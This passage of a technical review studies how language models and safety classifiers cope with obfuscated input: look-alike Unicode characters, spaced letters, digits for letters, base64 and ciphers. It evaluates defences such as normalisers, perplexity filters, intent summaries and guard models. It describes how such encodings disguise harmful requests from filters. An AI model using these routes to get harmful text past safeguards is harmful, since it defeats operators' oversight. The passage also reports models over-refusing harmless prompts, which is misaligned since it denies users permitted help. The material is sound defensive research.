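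Five of the tests change the spelling by swapping neighbouring letters, dropping letters, joining words, putting spaces between letters, or replacing letters with digits, as in "l8" for "late". Perspective, a commercial moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, detected 99% of explicit statements of hatred in normal spelling. In the five spelling tests, its accuracy ranged from 68% with digits to 89% with swapped letters.

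However, all the misspelled texts are hateful, so a program that labels everything as hateful would score 100% on all five tests. The tests include no misspelled harmless text, such as "I lvoe my neighbours". One of the other classifiers, a version of the language model BERT trained on labelled tweets, detected 44% to 70% of the misspelled hate, but it also labelled 78% of correctly spelled, harmless positive statements about the same groups as hateful. Its detections may therefore depend more on the names of the groups than on recovering the misspelled words.

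Röttger and colleagues say that their tests have only "negative predictive power". Failing a test reveals a weakness, but passing it shows only that one particular weakness is absent.

Language models now do better on the misspelled texts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results on the tests for Llama 3, which missed about 8% of hateful texts with added spaces and 6% of those with missing letters or with digits in place of letters. It mislabelled only 8% of neutral statements about groups, so it was not just reacting to the groups' names. But it labelled as hateful 94% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it. The model seems to recognise misspelled words well but give too little weight to why the writer is using them.

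Later versions extend the tests to other languages but do not fill the gap in the design. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Chinese script, again using hateful text. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with 22 tests per language. It leaves out spelling variants to simplify translation, although another passage of the paper mentions such tests for three of the four languages. An earlier companion set for Singapore includes them for Mandarin and Singlish. In *SEAHateCheck*, models did worst on harmless texts that quote or mention hate to oppose it, and they also struggled with negated hate, so models still confuse using hateful words with mentioning them across languages.

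### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies an idea similar to *HateCheck*'s to refusals instead of labels. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process (a running program) or gut a fish. It also contains 200 unsafe contrasts, written with as few changes as possible, for example by replacing the process with a person. A model that refuses any prompt containing the word "kill" will refuse both versions.

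The researchers labelled the responses by hand. The table gives the share that were full refusals, leaving out replies that refused in part.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 91.1 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5% | 14.0% | 83.5 points |
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 61.5 points |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 77.9 points |
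| Mistral 7B | 23.5% | 0.8% | 22.7 points |

GPT-4 and both versions of Llama 2 differ by at most two points on unsafe prompts, but by up to 32 points on safe ones. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found with look-alike characters had therefore already appeared in ordinary text. With its original system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, Llama 2 treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. The researchers attribute such errors to lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to react to certain words because they appeared mostly in unsafe examples during training.

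The prompts are single English sentences in ordinary spelling. A noisy version, with questions like "How do I klil a Python proces?", would help distinguish three kinds of model. A model that matches the exact string "kill" should refuse less often when the word is misspelled, whether the prompt is safe or unsafe. A model that corrects the spelling and then applies the same crude rule should still refuse both. Only a model that identifies what the user wants to kill should refuse the unsafe prompts and answer the safe ones in either spelling.

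*XSTest* in ordinary spelling has become too easy for current models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent the prompts of ten public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe *XSTest* prompts. The rates were higher on two newer sets designed to provoke false refusals, at 6% to 33% on *OR-Bench-Hard* and 15% to 45% on *FalseReject*. Jordan used the test sets' own "harmless" labels, so some of these refusals may be defensible.

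*XSTest* still detects side effects of added defences. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model with added defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, but two of those defences raised refusals on *XSTest* by 8 and 16 percentage points. Harmless requests that look nothing like harmful ones are therefore a poor control, and this presumably holds for encoded requests too.

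Jordan's data also include JailbreakBench, where Zhang and colleagues got their prompts. In plain text, the six commercial models have harm gaps between 0.65 and 0.87. Three of the four small models fall in the same range, so newer and larger models do not always have larger gaps. These figures count only the model's own refusals. For Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked about as many prompts across all ten sets as the model refused, and including those blocks raises its gap on JailbreakBench from 0.67 to 0.82. A test with noisy input should record which component stopped each request, because the classifier and the model may not process noisy text equally well.

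A test can also grade requests by risk instead of dividing them into two kinds. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses biological research prompts at several levels of risk, and refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% across models. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign prompts but only 52% of the borderline ones, a reversal that its overall refusal rate would not show. This suggests that its refusals do not follow the risk.

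### Limits, and the case for refusing encoded text

The evidence on harm gaps in encoded text comes from four small models and mainly from one encoding. It does not directly cover the leading commercial systems, which Jordan tested only in ordinary text. With look-alike characters, all four models refused at least 91% of harmful requests, leaving almost no room for the rate to rise. The encoding may make models treat harmful and harmless requests alike, or it may raise refusal rates for both until the rate for harmful requests can go no higher. Zhang and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. They also set every threshold for their checks on the same 200 requests they used for the results.

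The verdicts come from a language model. When two models from other developers relabelled 200 responses, the judge's estimated error rate was about 4% to 5% in each direction, which is small compared with the 0.61 difference in harm gap. But one of the two models declined to label 27 responses, most of which were to harmful requests, and no person checked this set. Simpler methods are less accurate. Jordan found that searching for typical opening refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% from the judges, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. Röttger and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-4 began a helpful reply with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

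When Zhang and colleagues repeated a run, only 12% to 58% of responses came out identical, even though the models always chose the most likely token. This happens because small rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. The harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06 between runs, so differences that small between models are weak evidence that the models differ.

Whether a model should answer encoded text is a separate question. Few people have a legitimate reason to write in look-alike characters, so an operator could reasonably refuse all such text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. In *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is acceptable if it makes a model much safer. Under a policy of refusing all encoded text, a harm gap of zero would be the intended result, but the high refusal rate still would not be evidence that the model recognises harm.

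Whether blanket refusal is worthwhile depends on who sends the text. If a share *p* of messages with look-alike characters is harmful, then at the two models' refusal rates for such messages, Llama correctly refuses an extra 0.08*p* of them compared with Qwen, and wrongly refuses an extra 0.69(1 − *p*). If both kinds of error count equally, blanket refusal is better only when *p* is above about 90%. If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold falls to about 46%. For an operator whose users mostly paste such characters in by accident, *p* would be far below either figure.

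## Normalising text by fixed rules

An operator can replace look-alike characters with plain ones before a model or classifier reads a message, rather than refuse every message that contains them. A rule-based normaliser does this with lookup tables and short procedures. It always gives the same output for the same input and adds little delay. A language model can also rewrite the text and make more use of context, but its output is less predictable. Because fixed rules don't depend on what a message means, a rule that repairs one message can damage another.

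### Unicode normalisation forms

Unicode identifies each character by a code point, a number such as U+0061 for "a". Some letters can be represented in more than one way. "Ç", for example, can be a single code point or a "C" followed by a combining cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such sequences canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers characters with the same basic identity but a different appearance or behaviour, such as a circled "1" and a plain "1".

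Normalization Form C (NFC) makes canonically equivalent strings identical in three steps. It splits each character into its parts, puts any combining marks in a standard order, and recombines the parts wherever a single character exists for them. NFKC does the same but also replaces compatibility variants in the first step. NFD and NFKD match NFC and NFKC respectively but skip the last step.

NFC is suitable for almost any text, and the World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content. NFKC repairs much more, turning bold, circled and full-width letters into plain ones. It would probably have made the bold alphabet readable to Mistral-7B, which couldn't decode it. But NFKC also turns "10² metres" into "102 metres", and "1¼ tablets" into something that reads as "11/4 tablets". The Unicode Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

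None of the four forms changes ASCII-only text (ASCII is the basic character set on an English keyboard), so "Doctro" and "p4ssword" pass through unaltered. The forms also can't rejoin the Chinese character 加 when it is written as 力口, because 力 and 口 are complete characters in Unicode.

### Look-alike letters and the skeleton

In this example, the request "Reset password for user 21" is typed with a full-width "R" (U+FF32) and a Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) in "password". The table gives the code points of three characters after each step.

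| Step | Resulting text | First letter | "a" in "password" | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Ｒeset pаssword for user 21 | U+FF32 | U+0430 | U+0031 |
| NFC | Ｒeset pаssword for user 21 | U+FF32 | U+0430 | U+0031 |
| NFKC | Reset pаssword for user 21 | U+0052 | U+0430 | U+0031 |
| Replace Cyrillic look-alikes | Reset password for user 21 | U+0052 | U+0061 | U+0031 |
| Full skeleton, for comparison only | Reset password for user 2l | U+0052 | U+0061 | U+006C |

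NFKC repairs the full-width "R" because Unicode's data records it as a variant of the ordinary letter. The Cyrillic "а" has no such entry because it is a separate letter that only looks like the Latin "a". Repairing it requires a table that matches characters by appearance.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides such a table. It maps each character to a prototype, a character or short sequence that stands for everything resembling it. To compute a string's skeleton, a program takes these steps:

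1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Text with right-to-left characters first needs rearranging into the order in which it appears on screen. Two strings *X* and *Y* are confusable if they have the same skeleton:

skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*)

For this comparison, any character can serve as the prototype, as long as all characters that look alike get the same one. The standard maps the digit "1" to a lower-case "l", so the last row of the table ends in "2l". A model that received this skeleton might look for the wrong account. The Unicode Consortium says skeletons are not intended for display and compares them to hash codes, which programs use to match data without reading it.

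To use skeletons as intended, a filter can compute and compare them for each word in a message and each word on a reference list. It then matches "pаssword", with the Cyrillic letter, to "password" and leaves the message as the user wrote it.

#### Genuine mixed-script text

The standard deals with identifiers, such as usernames and domain names, and applying its table to whole messages causes problems. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, consists entirely of letters that resemble Latin ones, so replacing them produces "cop". One precaution is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. The standard classes a string as mixed-script if no script is common to all its characters. Japanese does not count as mixed-script because the standard treats its several scripts as one writing system.

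This rule repairs "pаssword" but leaves the Russian word "сор" unchanged. Because it tests each word separately, it also leaves "Gmail" unchanged in a Russian sentence. But it could turn the biological term "α-helix" into "a-helix", and it misses words written entirely in look-alikes from one other script, such as a Cyrillic imitation of "scope".

The table also changes over time. Unicode guarantees that existing characters will normalise the same way in every later version, but it doesn't guarantee that their skeletons will stay the same. Constable (2026), who chairs the Unicode Technical Committee, announced significant revisions to the look-alike data for version 18.0. An operator who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update, and should also retest any filter that relies on them.

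### Accents and invisible characters

Some normalisers also remove accents by splitting each letter from its marks and deleting the marks. This restores words with stray accents, but it also changes the Polish "sąd" (court) to "sad" (orchard) and the name "José" to "Jose". The loss is often small in English, but much greater in languages where marks distinguish common words.

Only some invisible characters are safe to delete. A zero-width space inside "password" splits the word for a tokenizer without changing how it looks, so deleting it is a clear improvement. But the zero-width joiner and non-joiner control how neighbouring characters connect, and deleting them can damage a word. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names" without it. In Malayalam, the word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without its non-joiner, and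 in Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" looks unacceptable without its joiner.

Many emoji depend on joiners too. The female astronaut emoji is a woman and a rocket connected by a joiner, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate emoji.

For identifiers, the standard recommends allowing joiners only where the writing system needs them, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. A normaliser for ordinary messages could likewise delete joiners between Latin letters, where they normally have no function, and keep them in Persian, Indian scripts and emoji.

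### Spacing and repeated letters

The next rules deal with visible changes, such as "r e s e t" for "reset" or "pleeease" for "please". One rule joins single letters separated by spaces. Another shortens long runs of the same letter, usually to two, because "committee" and "password" need their double letters. "Pleeease" then becomes "pleease", which a spelling corrector still has to fix. A third rule may turn digits back into letters, as in "p4ssword".

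These rules damage text in which exact characters matter. A rule that shortens every run of a repeated character to two changes "www" to "ww", the number 1000 to 100, and the JavaScript operator "===" to "==", which performs a different comparison. Collapsing spaces can also break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to group lines. A normaliser therefore needs to recognise web addresses, numbers and code first and leave them unchanged.

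### Spelling correction

A simple spelling corrector looks for words that aren't in its dictionary. For each one, it collects dictionary words that are one or two edits away. It then chooses the most likely candidate:

*ŵ* = argmax P(*w*) × P(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* is the string the user typed and *w* is a candidate word. P(*w*) is the probability of *w*, either on its own or given the preceding words, and P(*x* | *w*) is the probability of typing *x* when *w* was meant. For "doctro", the corrector would choose "doctor", a common word only one swap of adjacent letters away.

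A corrector that checks only unknown words will miss "weak" typed for "week". It may also change correct names, technical terms and dialect. If its dictionary lacks the name "Kiril", "Can you help Kiril reset his password?" could become "Can you help kill reset his password?", since "kill" is two edits away. A harmless request would then reach a safety filter with an alarming word in it. A correction could equally remove the word that makes a request harmful.

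### Decoding marked spans

A normaliser can also decode parts of a message. In base64, "reset" becomes "cmVzZXQ=", and a program can reverse this exactly. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) decodes base64 passages and adds the label "DECODED" before the text reaches a small classifier, which would otherwise have trouble distinguishing encoded requests from harmless text.

It is difficult to decide what counts as encoded text. The printed formula checks whether any four consecutive characters belong to the base64 alphabet, which includes all ordinary letters and digits. Almost any English message would meet this condition. For example, "Reset" meets it because it contains "Rese". The software may use stricter patterns, but a normaliser needs more evidence than this before it decodes anything.

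The safest approach is to decode only passages that the user has marked as encoded. Without such marks, the rule can require a minimum length and check that the result is readable text. "Rese" fails the second check because it decodes to three bytes that don't form valid text. Limits on length and on the number of layers prevent a passage encoded many times from keeping the program busy indefinitely.

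### Idempotence and the order of steps

A normaliser *N* is idempotent if running it a second time changes nothing:

*N*(*N*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*)

When several components normalise the same message, such as the chat application and the guard model, they can end up working on different text unless the procedure is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. All four Unicode normalisation forms are idempotent, and any chain of them is equivalent to a single form. The skeleton is also idempotent, although errors in the data files before version 7.0 caused some exceptions.

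A sequence of idempotent rules may not itself be idempotent. Suppose one rule shortens any run of a repeated letter to two, and the next joins spaced letters. In "c o o o l", no identical letters are adjacent, so the first rule does nothing and the second produces "coool". A second pass through both rules gives "cool". If the rules are applied in the opposite order, the first pass gives "cool".

Applying rules in the wrong order can also destroy information that a later rule needs. If someone types "reset password" with one space between letters and two between words, a program that joins the letters first can recover both words. If it first reduces every run of spaces to one, it loses the word boundary and produces "resetpassword".

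The Unicode steps also interact with the others. When a zero-width space separates an "e" from its combining accent, NFC can't combine them. Deleting the space afterwards puts them side by side, so NFC has to run again.

NFKC and the look-alike table can give different letters for the same character. The long s, "ſ", becomes "s" under NFKC but looks more like an "f". A program that applies NFKC first turns "ſave" into "save", while one that goes by appearance first could turn it into "fave". The blogger paultendo counted 31 such conflicts in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, but that was before the revisions for version 18.0.

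Decoding should generally come early, because base64 depends on exact characters, including their case, and a spelling corrector that ran first could make the passage impossible to decode. Decoding one layer at a time also breaks idempotence, since each run removes another layer from text encoded twice. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks commands before an AI agent runs them on a computer, avoids open-ended decoding by applying a fixed sequence of limited rewrites in a single pass.

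### Results for a Polish safety classifier

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) measured how much fixed rules help a 124-million-parameter classifier that labels Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their normaliser replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins spaced letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged, and it doesn't correct spelling.

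The researchers altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways and compared the classifier's labels with and without normalisation. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The changed-label rate is the share of labels, five per prompt, that differ from those the classifier gave the unaltered text.

| Alteration | Macro F1, raw | Macro F1, normalised | Labels changed, raw | Labels changed, normalised |
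|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Macro F1 was 0.496 on unaltered text, and the alterations lowered it by 0.091 on average. The paper's phrase "recovers +6.9 pp of the drop" means that normalising raised the score by 6.9 percentage points, from 0.405 to 0.473 after rounding, which is about three quarters of the loss. For the heavy combination, normalising recovered only about half of the loss.

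The normaliser does not restore missing accents, so they did not affect the comparison. Restoring them would require guessing which word the writer meant, and the classifier already performed well without them.

The setup favours the normaliser. The researchers created the alterations themselves, wrote rules to reverse most of them, and had also trained the classifier on three of the six kinds. They describe the test as "partly closed loop" and say it doesn't show how the rules would perform against someone who adapts to them.

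The results are also a poor measure of false alarms, because about 97% of the prompts carry the crime label and the set contains almost no safe text. With the same thresholds, the classifier wrongly flagged 57.8% of harmless texts in a Polish version of *HateCheck* and 85.5% in a collection of moderated posts. A changed label isn't necessarily an error, because the original label may have been wrong. The fall from 8.7% to 3.0% therefore shows that normalising made the classifier more consistent, but not that the classifier became good at telling harmful text from harmless text.

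### Normalising the training data

Normalising a classifier's training examples can have a disadvantage, even if normalising the new text it reads helps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a different task, detecting whether a person or an AI system wrote an English text. The paper's normaliser replaces look-alike letters, standardises punctuation, removes accents and invisible characters, and collapses spaces.

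Part of the training data comes from RAID, a benchmark that contains each text in its original form and in several altered forms. Normalisation turned texts with look-alike letters, zero-width spaces or irregular spacing back into exact copies of the originals, and deduplication then removed the copies. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The model could therefore no longer learn from these altered examples.

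The researchers trained one detector on raw text and another on normalised text, then tested each on both kinds of text. They measured the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Test text raw | Test text normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Normalised | 79.48% | 94.52% |

The detector did worst when trained on normalised text and tested on raw text, which contained alterations absent from its training data. It identified 11.05% of AI-written texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and normalising the test text as well raised both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

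Nearly all of the benefit came from those two of the twelve categories of alteration. On three other test sets, which contained no such characters, the average accuracy of the four combinations differed by no more than 0.41 percentage points. Normalising therefore did little harm to ordinary English in those sets, but this does not show whether it would harm Persian or Polish.

When the test text is normalised, training on raw text scores 2.05 points higher than training on normalised text, but this difference is too small to be reliable. The researchers trained each version only once, and in a separate check, three training runs with the same settings differed by up to 10.68 points. The drop to 79.48% is larger than 10.68 points, and the missing examples clearly explain it.

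Detecting AI-written text doesn't require recognising harm, so these percentages don't carry over to safety classifiers. But the reason for the drop may well apply to them, because normalising the training data removes altered examples whatever the labels mean. The Korean toxicity classifier described earlier also improved greatly when it trained on altered text. A safety classifier could keep its varied training examples and still normalise new messages, but that combination would need testing on matched harmful and harmless requests.

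### Replacing the raw text or keeping both versions

The simplest design sends only the normalised text onwards. Every later component works from the same string, and the model doesn't have to handle strange characters. But if a rule makes a mistake, no later component can correct it. Some requests also depend on the original form. If a user asks a model to correct the spelling of "I lvoe my neighbours", a normaliser may fix the sentence first, leaving the model with nothing to correct. Similarly, if someone asks why a website rejects a password containing "²", the normaliser may change the character to "2" before the model sees it.

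Keeping both versions avoids this loss. In *CARE*, Liu and colleagues keep the original command beside the normalised one so that later checks can search either. A chat system could give the model the user's original text while a classifier checks both versions. The model would then receive names, code and quotations as the user typed them, and the classifier might detect a word in the normalised version that it missed in the original.

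This design also has drawbacks. If the classifier blocks a message when either the raw or the normalised version looks harmful, it misses fewer harmful messages but raises more false alarms. For example, if it wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages in their raw form and 5% after normalisation, it will block between 5% and 8% of them, depending on how far the two groups overlap. If the classifier checks only the normalised version while the model reads the raw one, its result may not apply to the request that the model answers.

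A prompt that includes both the original and the normalised text has to label them so that the model can distinguish them. But a label such as "DECODED" could itself make the model refuse harmless requests more often, as Zhang and colleagues' template did with Llama-3.1-8B.

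## Filters, rewriters and guard models in front of the model

Fixed rules repair only the alterations their authors anticipated. Operators can add other layers around a model, most of which use their own language model.

| Layer | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The user's message | A language model measures how predictable the tokens are | The same message, or a block |
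| Re-tokenization | The user's message | A program splits the text into smaller tokens | The same text as a different token sequence |
| Rewriter or intent summary | The user's message | A language model restates the message in plain words | A new text for a model to check or answer |
| Guard model | The user's message or the model's answer | A classifier judges whether the text is harmful | A label, "safe" or "unsafe" |

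Perplexity filters and re-tokenization do not interpret a message's request, but rewriters and guard models have to, so they can fail at reading, recovery or judgment just as the main model can.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a message of *n* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it is:

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) )

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The filter blocks a message whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. Fluent text has low perplexity, while misspellings, most ciphers and random characters have high perplexity.

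A perplexity filter with a fixed threshold is more likely to block a short question with one typo than a long letter with one typo. If a model gives the four tokens of a short question the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. A typo that lowers one of the 0.25s to 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 11. The same typo in a message of 40 tokens raises the perplexity by only about 15%.

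In *SAID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter and several other defences on older open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used six kinds of prompt that disguise a harmful request, and another language model rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). With Vicuna-7B, the filter lowered the average rating from 4.80 to 1.00 for prompts containing gibberish, but the rating stayed at 4.86 for one kind written in readable language. The filter also lowered usefulness ratings for ordinary requests from 3.84 to 3.59 out of 5, presumably because it blocked some of them.

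### Re-tokenization

Re-tokenization keeps every character but splits the text into smaller tokens, for example by skipping some of the tokenizer's merges at random. A prompt tuned to a particular token sequence may then lose its effect, but the model can still understand ordinary words by combining their fragments.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, re-tokenization lowered Vicuna-7B's average harm rating from 4.34 to 3.12, but it also lowered usefulness from 3.84 to 3.32. With the larger Vicuna-13B, the harm rating rose slightly, from 3.05 to 3.12. One possible reason is that re-tokenization disrupts the model's own refusal as well as the disguise, since Geh and colleagues found that unusual splits can make safety training less effective.

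### Six defences on encoded text

Maskey and colleagues added six defences, one at a time, to GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. They then repeated their decoding experiment with the four ciphers they class as easy. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly.

| Defence | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
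| Perplexity filter | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Re-tokenization | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard on the input | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard on the output | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o checks its own output | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The perplexity filter roughly halved decoding for all three kinds of text. Its effect depended on the cipher rather than on whether the content was harmful. On the three-place shift, exact decoding fell from 90% to 10% for harmless texts and from 76% to 6% for harmful instructions. On Morse code, the filter made almost no difference to either. Morse probably passes because it repeats a few symbols in predictable patterns, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

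Re-tokenization reduced exact decoding of Morse code from 86% to 29% for harmless texts and from 86% to 12% for harmful instructions, but left it at about 90% for harmful responses. Nothing in the method explains this difference, so the result needs replicating before anyone builds on it.

Llama Guard had little effect in front of GPT-4o, where it received only the encoded text. The same kind of guard was much more effective behind GPT-4o, where it received the decoded text and stopped most of the harmful passages while letting almost all the harmless ones through.

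The output checks also suppressed the decoding of harmful instructions. Llama Guard cut the decoding rate from 0.42 to 0.05, a drop that Maskey and colleagues count as over-refusal. By that standard, it made about as many wrong blocks as right ones, since it cut the rate of harmful responses from 0.47 to 0.12. An operator who considers any decoded harmful text to be harmful output would count both drops as successes. A guard that checks only the output can't distinguish a request for advice from a request for transcription.

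The researchers suggest that an input layer should warn the main model about a suspicious message instead of blocking it. The model could then decode the message and respond more cautiously. They also propose training small filters to read the ciphers that the main model can read. For base64, a program can do the decoding, as in the Reflex-Guard system. Ahmed and colleagues report that its preprocessing takes under 0.1 milliseconds of the 37.6 needed for the whole check. They also report that the system catches 95.9% of harmful prompts, but any such figure depends on the threshold, since a lower one catches more harmful prompts and blocks more harmless ones.

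### Intent summaries

A language model can repair spelling and interpret a request in one step. Given "hw do i gut a fsh", it might write "The user wants to know how to clean a fish." A safety check can then run on this sentence, which has no typos and makes the harmless purpose explicit.

SAID, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, uses the main model for this task:

1. The model summarises the message as one or more short statements of what the user wants. If the message is longer than 500 tokens, a program first cuts it into segments, and the model summarises each one.
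2. A program adds a short prefix to each summary and sends it to the model as a new request.
3. If the model refuses any of these requests, the system rejects the original message. Otherwise, the model answers the original message.

For each model, the researchers chose the prefix from 50 candidates, taking the one that produced the most refusals of harmful test prompts while keeping useful answers to harmless ones above a set minimum. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internal activations.

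The table compares SAID with the undefended model and four other defences. In Paraphrasing, a model rewords the message before answering it. Intention Analysis also has the model work out what the user wants before it answers. Harm and usefulness are average ratings out of 5, and time is the average per generated token relative to the undefended model.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B: harm | Usefulness | Time | Llama2-7B: harm | Usefulness | Time |
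|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 4.06 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity filter | 3.69 | 3.59 | 1.02 | 1.27 | 3.77 | 0.90 |
| Re-tokenization | 3.12 | 3.32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 3.27 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrasing | 2.73 | 3.71 | 2.99 | 1.08 | 3.85 | 1.40 |
| Intention Analysis | 1.06 | 3.33 | 2.21 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 2.31 |
| SAID | 1.05 | 3.76 | 1.32 | 1.03 | 4.00 | 1.04 |

Paraphrasing alone left Vicuna-7B with a harm rating of 2.73, possibly because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. Intention Analysis gave Llama2-7B the lowest possible harm rating but made its answers much less useful. SAID matched or nearly matched it on harm with a far smaller loss of usefulness. On a third model, Guanaco, SAID lowered harm from 4.16 to 1.27, with a more noticeable drop in usefulness from 3.66 to 3.39.

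The usefulness ratings come from 800 ordinary prompts and combine wrongful refusals with weaker answers, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The time ratio doesn't fully measure delay either, because the user waits for the summary and the trial requests before the answer begins.

The rule of rejecting a message if the model refuses any summary makes false alarms more likely in long messages. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless summary with probability *f*, and errors on different summaries are independent, the chance of rejecting a harmless message with *k* summaries is:

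1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If each summary independently has, for example, a 2% chance (*f*) of causing a wrongful rejection, a message with five summaries has a 9.6% chance of being wrongly rejected. The program that detects refusals also relies on phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I am unable", so it could mistake sympathy or confusion for a judgment of harm.

### Rewriting into plain English

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose a similar defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail. A rewriter model turns the input into a plain English instruction, the form that safety training covers best. The main model responds to this instruction first, and the user receives that response only if it is a refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input. The researchers recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, because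 a weaker one might fail to read an input that the main model understands.

The test compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used moderation toolkit from Nvidia, on GPT-4o, using requests in two altered image formats. In the table, "harmful successes" are harmful requests that received an answer with at least some harmful content.

| System | Harmful successes | False alarms on harmless requests |
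|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| The rewriting check on its own | 14% | 6% |

Both defences prevented most of the harmful answers, but NeMo Guardrails refused far more harmless requests. The harmless set had 90 instructions in each format, so the four-point rise in false alarms with the rewriting guardrail amounts to about seven refusals. The researchers read through the false alarms from the rewriting check used alone and found that most occurred because the refusal-detection program had misclassified GPT-4o's response.

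That program gives the same score to a refusal and to a failure to decode the request, so some of the blocks may be decoding failures. The experiment also did not include misspelled text. The approach should transfer to typing errors, since models are good at correcting them, but a correction could change the meaning of the request, and the tests with these image formats did not cover that problem.

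### Guard models on altered text

A guard model can read the noisy message directly. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, present a guard for Russian and English with only 0.6 billion parameters. It reads a message and compares its own scores, or logits, for two possible next words, "safe" and "unsafe":

*P*(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_safe − ℓ_unsafe))

It flags the message if this probability is above 0.5. The median check took 14.3 milliseconds, compared with 152.7 for a guard with 8 billion parameters in the same run. No normaliser runs before the check. Instead, the developers altered both harmful and harmless training examples in eight ways, so that odd characters alone would not indicate harm.

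The guard wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 harmless Russian requests in their original form (1.6%) and 500 of 3,599 altered ones (13.9%). This comparison exaggerates the effect of alteration, because the altered set was made from only 450 of the original requests, and the false-alarm rate on those was already 5.3% before alteration. Alteration therefore raised false alarms by a factor of about 2.6 on matched requests, and misses rose from 4.1% to 12.3%.

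| Alteration | Harmless example | In training? | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, matched requests | good morning | Yes | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | good morning | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | GOOD MORNING | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | gOod MorNInG | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | go*od mor-ning | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | g#od morn*ng | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
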